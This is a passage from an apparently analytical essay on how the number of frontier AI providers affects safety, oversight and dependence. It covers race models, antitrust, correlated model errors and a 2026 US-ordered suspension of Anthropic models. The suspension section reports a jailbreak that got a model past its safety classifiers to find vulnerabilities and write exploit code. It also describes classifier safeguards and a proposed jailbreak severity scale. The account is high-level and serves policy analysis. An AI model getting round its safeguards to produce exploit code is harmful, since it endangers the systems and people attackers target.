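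An agency with 60 evaluators could assign 12 to each of five frontier developers, but little more than one to each of the 47 language-model developers in the OECD's count. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government could assess them faster and more independently than the private assessors in a proposed US framework.

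With fewer developers, there are also fewer places from which a spy could steal a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies eventually combine perhaps four frontier projects into one public-private partnership. It predicts better security and higher safety standards, but acknowledges that a single project would be more bureaucratic and might impose one approach to training on everyone.

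Inspectors also need time and legal powers. Under the framework the Institute discusses, a government centre must evaluate each model before release but cannot block the release. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. Five companies that each release a model every month could overwhelm such a centre more easily than ten companies that each release one a year.

### The race model

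*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) uses a mathematical model to study the pressure to cut safety work. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

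A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if the team wins. The gain and the loss balance when

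s = µ / (en),

except that safety cannot exceed 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about the danger of its own AI. The benefit of a shortcut does not shrink in the same way, so everyone takes fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With µ at 2 and e at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

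| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge adds danger because it lets teams judge when a shortcut is worth taking, and a team that knows it is weak will take the risk. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its capability lead over the second team, Δ, limits how safe it can be. Its safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

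Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than shortcuts, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. When µ and e are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

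Because the knowledge in the model is about capability, a rule that made companies publish their progress might intensify a race, but the model is no reason to keep safety tests secret. A regulator could also collect progress reports without showing them to rivals.

The model leaves out some of the reasons real developers have to be careful. They release one AI system after another, and an unsafe one can drive away customers or lead to new laws. The model may also understate the danger of having many developers, because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If every developer had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing one in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be about 8 per cent with four developers and 33 per cent with twenty.

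### Three or four close rivals

In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said that the United States was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and that one overtook another on some benchmark every week (Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)). In the race model, such close competition would be dangerous. With e at 1 and capabilities public, a leader only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, whether it has one rival or twenty. Extra teams add danger mainly because they make it more likely that the runner-up is close behind. A market with one clear leader and many distant rivals could therefore be safer than one with two evenly matched labs.

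A market of three or four close rivals is small enough to inspect, but its developers face most of the pressure of competition. Anthropic cited this pressure when it dropped its implied promise to pause. The company later delayed a training run on its own, so competition doesn't always stop a developer from slowing down.

Close rivals could stop racing by agreeing to slow down together, which should be easier for a small group. An agreement among four companies requires trust between six pairs, compared with 1,081 pairs among 47 companies. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has written that it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

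But such an agreement resembles a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists forms of cooperation that range from testing each other's models to a joint pause, and warns that US antitrust law may deter such cooperation. A pause is among the legally riskiest forms because it restricts output. Sharing information can also be legally uncertain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began to exchange information about attempts to copy their models but were unsure how much they could legally share, according to a report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics.

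In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

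AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, a request the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests. A narrower Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), deals with how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models.

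Suspicion of a broad antitrust exemption seems justified, because four companies that can agree to delay a dangerous model can also agree to raise prices or to publish less about their tests. An exemption limited to specific safety measures, with a government official present when the companies meet, would keep much of the benefit and make abuse harder.

### Capture and leverage

A few firms may be easy to inspect but hard to control because of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the bodies meant to oversee it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's view that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". The paper argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

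Lobbying is easier to organise when an industry has few firms. Suppose a proposed rule would cost an industry $200 million a year. If the industry has four equal firms, each would save $50 million by defeating the rule and could sensibly pay for a $10 million campaign alone. If it has a hundred equal firms, each would save only $2 million, so one firm would have to persuade others to contribute. A government that runs its own services on a firm's model has another reason to be lenient with that firm, because a severe penalty might disrupt those services.

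*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also sees capture as a danger, but observes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. The bid for an antitrust exemption makes that record less reassuring. Companies can also capture policy without seeking a moat, by keeping rules weak. Competition does not prevent lobbying either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, one comment linked the AI race directly to more lobbying for deregulation. These arguments are mostly about incentives and do not measure how much concentration increases capture.

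A government with several AI suppliers can threaten to drop one of them. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, writes that a government with only one capable AI vendor "would have no leverage" and describes competition as "a governance tool". His example is from February 2026, when the US government excluded Anthropic while reaching an agreement with OpenAI. Grogan reads this as a deliberate strategy of keeping several vendors available. The events fit that reading, but they would look much the same if officials had fallen out with one company and turned to another.

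The threat to leave a supplier works only if the government can manage without that supplier, so a second contract is not enough if moving the work would take two years. Officials can use the threat to demand anything, from better safety tests to the removal of a restriction that most citizens would want to keep.

### How a shared algorithm can lower everyone's results

Having few suppliers can also lead many users to make the same mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing one system can be harmful even if it is more accurate than the alternatives and nothing unusual happens.

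Suppose two firms each want to hire one person from the same large pool, in which one applicant is a star and the rest are ordinary. Each firm can use its own recruiters, who rank the star first 60 per cent of the time, or buy an algorithm that does so 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the star ends up far down the list. The two firms' recruiters make mistakes independently, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. A coin toss decides who hires first, and the other firm takes the highest remaining person on its list.

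If both firms use the algorithm, one of them gets the star 80 per cent of the time, and both miss whenever the algorithm does. If both use their own recruiters, both miss the star only when both teams are wrong, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of the time, so one of them gets the star 84 per cent of the time. The table shows each firm's chance of hiring the star, with Firm 1's chance first.

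| | Firm 2 uses recruiters | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses recruiters** | 42%, 42% | 36%, 56% |
| **Firm 1 uses the algorithm** | 56%, 36% | 40%, 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. Both therefore buy it, and each has a 40 per cent chance of hiring the star, compared with 42 per cent if both had used recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under fairly general conditions on the errors in the rankings. If the algorithm ranked the star first more than 84 per cent of the time, the firms would do better by sharing it than by both using recruiters.

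*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms choosing selfishly lose at most half of the best possible total value, provided that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. In the example, the loss is much smaller. The firms find the star 80 per cent of the time when both use the algorithm, compared with 92 per cent under the best arrangement, where one uses the algorithm and the other uses its recruiters.

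Applicants may even gain when employers use the same algorithm. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) found that employers then get applicants they like less, but applicants are better off overall because those the algorithm selects get several offers and can choose the job they prefer.

### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

If models from different companies failed independently, using several would solve much of this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with multiple-choice answers from 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

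When two models both answered a HELM question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but on HELM the difference was only about two percentage points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

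The team also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, and simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of its list. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, so not all of the difference is error. Employers did best with each company's latest model, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

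Later studies of other tasks found similar patterns:

- **Forecasting:** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. If their errors are equally large, averaging the three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for independent forecasters. A surprising event can make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the correlation need not come from shared flaws.
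- **Programming:** *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Combining programs from different models helped more than combining several from one model, but majority voting brought less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed.
- **Mathematics:** Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, about twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. No way of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those problems.

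Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, challenge the usual interpretation of such results. Models may fail the same questions because those questions are hard, rather than because the models share the same flaws. When the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the extra agreement disappeared, and in some cases models agreed slightly less than expected. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' performance, so a blind spot shared by every model would make the affected questions look hard and hide the similarity. OpenAI's models did not look unusually alike when analysed on their own, but they did once other companies' models were added for comparison. The researchers could not determine whether question difficulty or shared blind spots explained the agreement.

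A second model that fails on the same hard cases as the first gives little protection against those failures, whether or not a shared flaw is the cause. It can still be a good backup if the first provider withdraws its model or has an outage, as long as the two do not depend on the same cloud.

Similar errors also make it harder to use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A regulator that used one company's model to test another's could miss the errors the two models share.

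Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Beyond Monoliths* to replace a few general models with many specialised ones, along with independent judges and a router that sends each question to the most suitable model. Several of them work for Martian, which develops such routers. Specialised models may well be easier to test, but Chen's results are discouraging for the router. On one set of questions, a perfect choice among 15 models would have raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. None of the four automatic routers tested captured more than about a tenth of that gain.

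### Which safety aims depend on the number

The strongest arguments for having few providers are that they are easier to inspect and that their models are easier to protect from theft. Easier coordination is also a good argument, if the law allows companies to agree on caution and an outsider can check their agreements. Having more providers helps customers who need a replacement or a credible threat to leave, but only if they have prepared to switch.

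The pressure to cut safety work depends more on the rules. In the race model with µ at 2, e at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, three teams choose a safety level of 0.67 and five choose 0.4. If a regulator enforces a minimum of 0.9, every team chooses 0.9 because each would still prefer a lower level, and the probability of disaster is 10 per cent with either three or five teams. The regulator must measure safety well enough to enforce the minimum, which is easier with fewer companies to inspect.

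Rules also matter more than the number of providers for limiting shared errors. A hospital that buys a second model for safety could require evidence that it succeeds on cases where the first one fails. A regulator could ask providers to test their models on the same questions and publish the individual answers, so that buyers could see where the models fail together. Kim and colleagues compared models using little more than this kind of data, because leaderboards already test many models on the same questions.

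## Who can cut off access to a model

A provider's home government can order it to stop supplying a model, even if the provider wants to continue. The US government gave Anthropic such an order in June 2026, and users worldwide lost access to the company's two newest models. In other disputes that year, Anthropic refused to supply the US military on the terms the military wanted, and the White House influenced which customers and testers could have new models first.

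### The June withdrawal

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use Anthropic's models to defend computer systems.

Anthropic received a US export-control order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday. The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes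 that the government did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

A program run by the developer Willison (2026) sent Fable 5 a one-word greeting about once a minute. The last reply came at 9:57 p.m. Washington time, just over four and a half hours after the order arrived. The next attempt produced an error message recommending Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. All of Anthropic's other models kept running.

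City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that Anthropic's executives held emergency talks with Commerce Department officials the following Monday. Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

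### The government's reasons

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

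Anthropic guards against such requests partly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block a conversation when it looks dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, the company sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. It had made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it argues that Amazon's researchers got responses that fell within the margin but were not dangerous. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the order kept very little from foreign attackers, who could have used one of the other models.

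The government may have had another reason. A paper from Social Cyber cites press reports that officials also objected to Anthropic giving a South Korean telecommunications company with links to China access to Mythos without their approval. Better safeguards on Fable 5 would not have resolved that objection. Since the letter gave no details, outsiders cannot tell how much each concern influenced the decision.

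Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that no provider can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every provider would stop nearly all new releases. The company gains from a high bar for intervention, but its complaint about procedure is still strong, because at the time of the shutdown it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak it was supposed to address.

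Officials can reply that they sometimes have to act quickly and that publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. A statute could address both concerns. For example, it could let the government suspend a model immediately but require it to give the provider written reasons within a few days and submit any secret evidence to a judge for review.

The order's legal basis was also open to question. QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* reports a debate about whether export controls cover remote access to a model on American machines, or only physical exports. It predicts that the government would simply change the regulations if it lost in court.

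### What Anthropic agreed to

The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to add guardrails, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and sends them to Opus 4.8 instead.

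Anthropic also made broader commitments. It promised to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic agreed to in order to get the models back.

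Within eighteen days, the US government contested a release, tested the safeguards and got them changed. Australia's government did not have comparable power over a provider after the Medicare breach, and neither did the users who protested over GPT-4o. It is less clear whether the public benefited. If Anthropic's tests are right, the changes made the model refuse programmers more often but took away almost nothing that attackers could use.

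To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same. A shared scale would give officials a clearer threshold for acting, but they would need to do some of the scoring themselves because the companies writing the scale are among those it would restrain.

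### What users lost

Most users probably lost little, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Few organisations could have come to depend on it in that time, and users could go back to the models they had used the week before.

Organisations were most exposed if their software automatically adopted the newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, advised them to search for uses they might have missed, such as those involving alternative model names or rules that route requests between models. It also told them not to treat Opus 4.8 as an automatic replacement. A company might first have to check its promises to customers, its rules on handling data and any requirement to validate a new model. A bank or hospital might need days to confirm that it was allowed to use the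 substitute.

Suppose a British software firm has 100 programmers who each cost £500 a day, and they are 5 per cent less productive with Opus 4.8 than with Fable 5. The suspension covered 12 working days in Britain. If the firm switched to Opus 4.8 at once, it lost 12 × £2,500 = £30,000 worth of work. If its tools stopped and took three days to fix, and the programmers were 30 per cent less productive during those days, it lost 3 × £15,000 + 9 × £2,500 = £67,500. On these assumptions, being unprepared added £37,500 to the loss, more than the cost of using the weaker model for the whole period.

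Mythos 5 was harder to replace because, by Anthropic's account, no other model was as good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to a Reuters report cited by the law firm CMS, US restrictions prevented many large British banks from getting Mythos, even though some American institutions had it. A bank without access cannot use the model to look for weaknesses in its own systems, while some competitors can.

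June was therefore a mild test of dependence. An order covering every Claude model would have forced deployers to switch to another company's models, then rewrite and retest their systems. An order covering every American frontier model would have left foreign users with Chinese models and any open-weight models they could run themselves.

### Britain's response

In August, the Financial Times reported that the UK Cabinet Office had told the business department to assess urgently what would happen if Britain lost access to frontier models. Lumenova AI, which sells AI governance software, summarises the report in *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026). The economic half of the review covers what it costs British firms to go without a new model for even a few weeks while foreign competitors use it. The security half covers whether foreigners with the newest models could exploit weaknesses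 in British systems before anyone fixed them. Officials expected to finish the review within weeks.

The same month, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey published a white paper on the problem. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) lists their five recommendations:

- Run frontier AI locally to guard against a "foreign kill switch", and don't try to build a British frontier model.
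- Record the risk of losing access in national risk registers and procurement terms.
- Negotiate guarantees of access with other governments, since commercial contracts are not enough.
- Invest in AI at a level a mid-sized country can afford, especially in training people.
- Keep spending on basic computer security.

The first recommendation would be difficult to carry out with the most capable closed models, because their developers would have to agree to put copies on British machines and the United States could use export controls to stop them. Open-weight models avoid that problem, but Woodward and Rogoyski warn that they may not be a safe fallback. The US government has reportedly considered restricting American organisations' use of Chinese open models. If it persuaded its allies to do the same, the United States could control both Britain's main supply of models and its backup.

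A guarantee between governments would give some protection that a contract with a provider does not. Anthropic's customers had contracts in June, but Anthropic still had to obey the order. A US government that had promised Britain access would at least face diplomatic consequences for breaking its word. It might still break the promise in an emergency, when Britain would need the models most.

The advice on basic security is the most immediately useful because it would help no matter who controlled the models. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that fixing familiar weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as unpatched software and default passwords, buys more protection per pound today than training an advanced model. The documented AI-assisted attacks they considered relied on such weaknesses.

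Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, and China built BeiDou because they feared the United States might deny them the GPS signal. Unexplained American limits on access to AI could lead allies to duplicate American models at similarly great expense.

The House of Commons science committee also warned, in a report on 7 July, that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, as quoted in eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Saran (2026) concludes in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* that Britain has to fix its start-up funding and build more of the technology itself. That may help in the long run, but it would do little for a bank that lost access to its model next month.

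### The Pentagon dispute

A provider has also restricted the US government's use of its models. Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on the military's classified networks, but the company did not allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it refused to loosen those limits. In February 2026, the Trump administration designated the company a "supply chain risk" and excluded it from federal contracts, as *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts. The exclusion led to a case in federal court in California.

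The Pentagon then made deals with other AI companies that appear to give it more control over how it uses their models, but it had trouble removing Claude from critical systems. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement, although it was using OpenAI's models more widely.

Replacing a model may be difficult partly because the military often gets AI models inside other companies' products. The Maven Smart System, which the military uses to choose targets, combines battlefield data with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The government paid for its development, but the data company Palantir owns it and licenses it back. Replacing a model in such a system would probably require work from Palantir as well as a Pentagon decision.

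The rest of the government also found Anthropic hard to give up. By early May, the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the designation and use the company's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

Dependence on Claude slowed the Pentagon's departure from Anthropic but did not force it to accept the company's limits. The Pentagon could negotiate better terms with other providers for new work while its older systems still relied on Claude. This suggests that a government locked in to one provider does not have to accept that provider's terms, at least where rivals want the contract.

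Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that one private company should not set the rules for the US military. Many people who support Anthropic's limits could agree. But when the Pentagon replaces one supplier's terms with another's, officials and company lawyers still decide the rules. Congress could pass laws limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would apply whichever model the military used.

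Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee military AI, starting with the systems that hold the data. They accept that this would cost more at first, but it would leave the military less exposed to suppliers leaving suddenly. In 2018, Google withdrew from Project Maven, the programme behind the targeting system, after thousands of its employees protested, and the Pentagon had to find other suppliers.

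### Approval before release

The Trump administration initially took a hands-off approach to AI and removed Biden-era rules that required safety reviews of frontier models, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. On 2 June 2026, it partly reversed this approach with an executive order on advanced AI. Under the order, companies can voluntarily give the government a preview of certain models before any other partner sees them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that a classified threshold determines which models count. The preview can begin 30 days before general release, and the order says that it creates no licensing requirement.

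Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had reportedly not planned a limit, but it agreed. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives told reporters the voluntary process in the order did not yet exist. OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*.

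General release followed twelve days later, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4*. Customers who had to wait could keep using OpenAI's earlier models, so they did not lose a service they already had.

It is debatable how voluntary this was. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but the request came two weeks after the government had forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw two models. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners who get their most powerful models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

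In early August, US officials met technology companies to finalise a review process for new models. The process covers only closed models, and it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details (TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release*, 2026). Leaving out open-weight models is an odd choice on safety grounds, because the government can have a closed model withdrawn if it proves dangerous after release, but not an open-weight one.

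### British testers lose their early access

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

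Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House reversed its request in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The institute had gone 17 days without early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute had no legal means of regaining access sooner, because it relies entirely on the companies' goodwill. They add that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

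Unlike the loss of Fable 5, which deprived British users of a product, this dispute reduced the British public's ability to check products it would soon be using. The institute could still test a model after its release, but people would already be exposed to any fault it found.

### Providers, home governments and the affected public

A provider can cut off a customer, as Anthropic did with Windsurf. The provider's home government has more power, because it can give the provider orders. The affected public may have no formal power over either.

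| Decision | Who decided | Reason given | Who could challenge it | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department for foreigners; Anthropic for everyone else | National security | Anthropic, through talks or the courts | Other Claude models for Fable 5; no equal for Mythos 5 |
| Keep limits on military use | Anthropic | Objection to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | The Pentagon, by bargaining or changing supplier | Rival models, after difficult changes to existing systems |
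| Exclude Anthropic from federal contracts | Trump administration | Supply-chain risk | Anthropic, through the courts | The same rival models |
| Limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Security | OpenAI, by refusing | Earlier models |
| Withhold models from British testers | Anthropic, at the White House's request | Secure US systems first | British ministers, by lobbying | Testing after release |

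Unlike foreign users, American users can vote against the US government if they dislike its decisions, though secrecy makes those decisions hard to judge. RUSI says the question of access has shifted "from open politics into the narrower register of national security", where outsiders have less say.

A home government's power over a provider can still serve the public. A government that could never stop a release would have to trust the provider's judgement, and Anthropic itself does not want that. The American public would have much better oversight if officials had to publish their reasons afterwards and defend them in court. This would help foreign users too, but only when their interests matched those of Americans.

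Britain could try to gain more control by law. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed gaps in British regulation, including the lack of powers to obtain access to models and to stop them. If Parliament banned the sale of any frontier model that the AI Security Institute had not tested, and the White House again asked companies to withhold their models from the institute, Britain would have to go without the new models or drop the testing requirement. The companies would want their British customers back, so they might take Britain's side in Washington.

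The argument about dependence fits well here, because a government whose hospitals and banks cannot do without a model has less leverage to demand an inspection. Other factors also matter. Britain's request for an exemption failed in June, but the country regained its early access in October without passing a law or finding another supplier.

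## Essential facilities in United States law

When a provider cuts off a deployer on its own initiative, as Anthropic did with Windsurf, the deployer might ask a court to restore its access. In the United States, its lawyers would probably consider the essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist may have to share an input that its rivals need in order to compete and cannot reasonably duplicate. Plaintiffs rarely win with it, and most deployers of frontier models would have a weak case.

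### The freedom to refuse

The main US antitrust law is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and section 2 prohibits monopolising a market or trying to. A company with a monopoly breaks section 2 only if it gained or kept its power by anticompetitive conduct, rather than through a better product or good luck. Charging high prices does not by itself break section 2.

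In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court said that the Sherman Act does not restrict a private company's right to choose whom it deals with, as long as the company does not intend to create or maintain a monopoly. An AI provider may therefore turn a customer away because it distrusts the customer's product or wants the computing capacity for someone else. The exceptions mostly concern monopolists that refuse to deal with rivals, and groups of companies that act together to shut out a rival.

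### Bridges, power lines and telephones

In the early twentieth century, 24 railway lines met at St. Louis, but none passed through the city. The Mississippi was too wide for each railway to build its own bridge, and steep hills left little room for new track. Fourteen of the railways jointly owned the Terminal Railroad Association, which had gained control of both railway bridges, the connecting lines and a competing ferry company. Other railways could use these facilities, apparently for the same charges as the owners, but had no right to do so. Any owner could veto a new member.

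The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912) that a group of railways could not share the city's terminals and keep others out. Railways could normally do this because the others could build their own terminals, but that was not possible in St. Louis. The government wanted to break up the association, but the Court thought that a unified system was useful to the public. It gave the owners 90 days to propose a plan for admitting any railway as a co-owner or user on equal terms. If they failed, the association would be broken up.

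Otter Tail Power sold electricity to the public in 465 of the 510 towns in its part of Minnesota and the Dakotas. When its franchises expired, a few towns voted to run their own local networks. Otter Tail refused to sell wholesale power to two of them, Elbow Lake and Hankinson, or to carry power that other suppliers were willing to sell them. Elbow Lake built its own generating plant, while Hankinson gave up its plan and renewed Otter Tail's franchise.

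In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the US Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that these refusals were illegal and upheld an order requiring Otter Tail to sell and carry the power. Otter Tail had argued that it would lose business if more towns left. The majority replied that a company should protect itself with better service and lower costs. The dissenters would have left the matter to the Federal Power Commission, which already had some authority to order connections.

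MCI competed with AT&T to carry business telephone calls between cities, using microwave radio. It needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers at each end, and AT&T refused some connections. In April 1974, the day after an appeals court lifted an injunction, AT&T ordered its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers on 24 hours' notice. A week later, the communications regulator ordered AT&T to provide the connections. By then MCI had put off building 15 of its 34 planned routes and dismissed almost a third of its staff.

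AT&T said it had honestly believed it did not have to provide these connections. MCI answered with AT&T's own documents, which suggested "buying time" through "delaying tactics". The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the jury's finding on these refusals in *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983). It rejected some of the jury's other findings and ordered a new trial on the $1.8 billion in damages.

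### Aspen and Trinko

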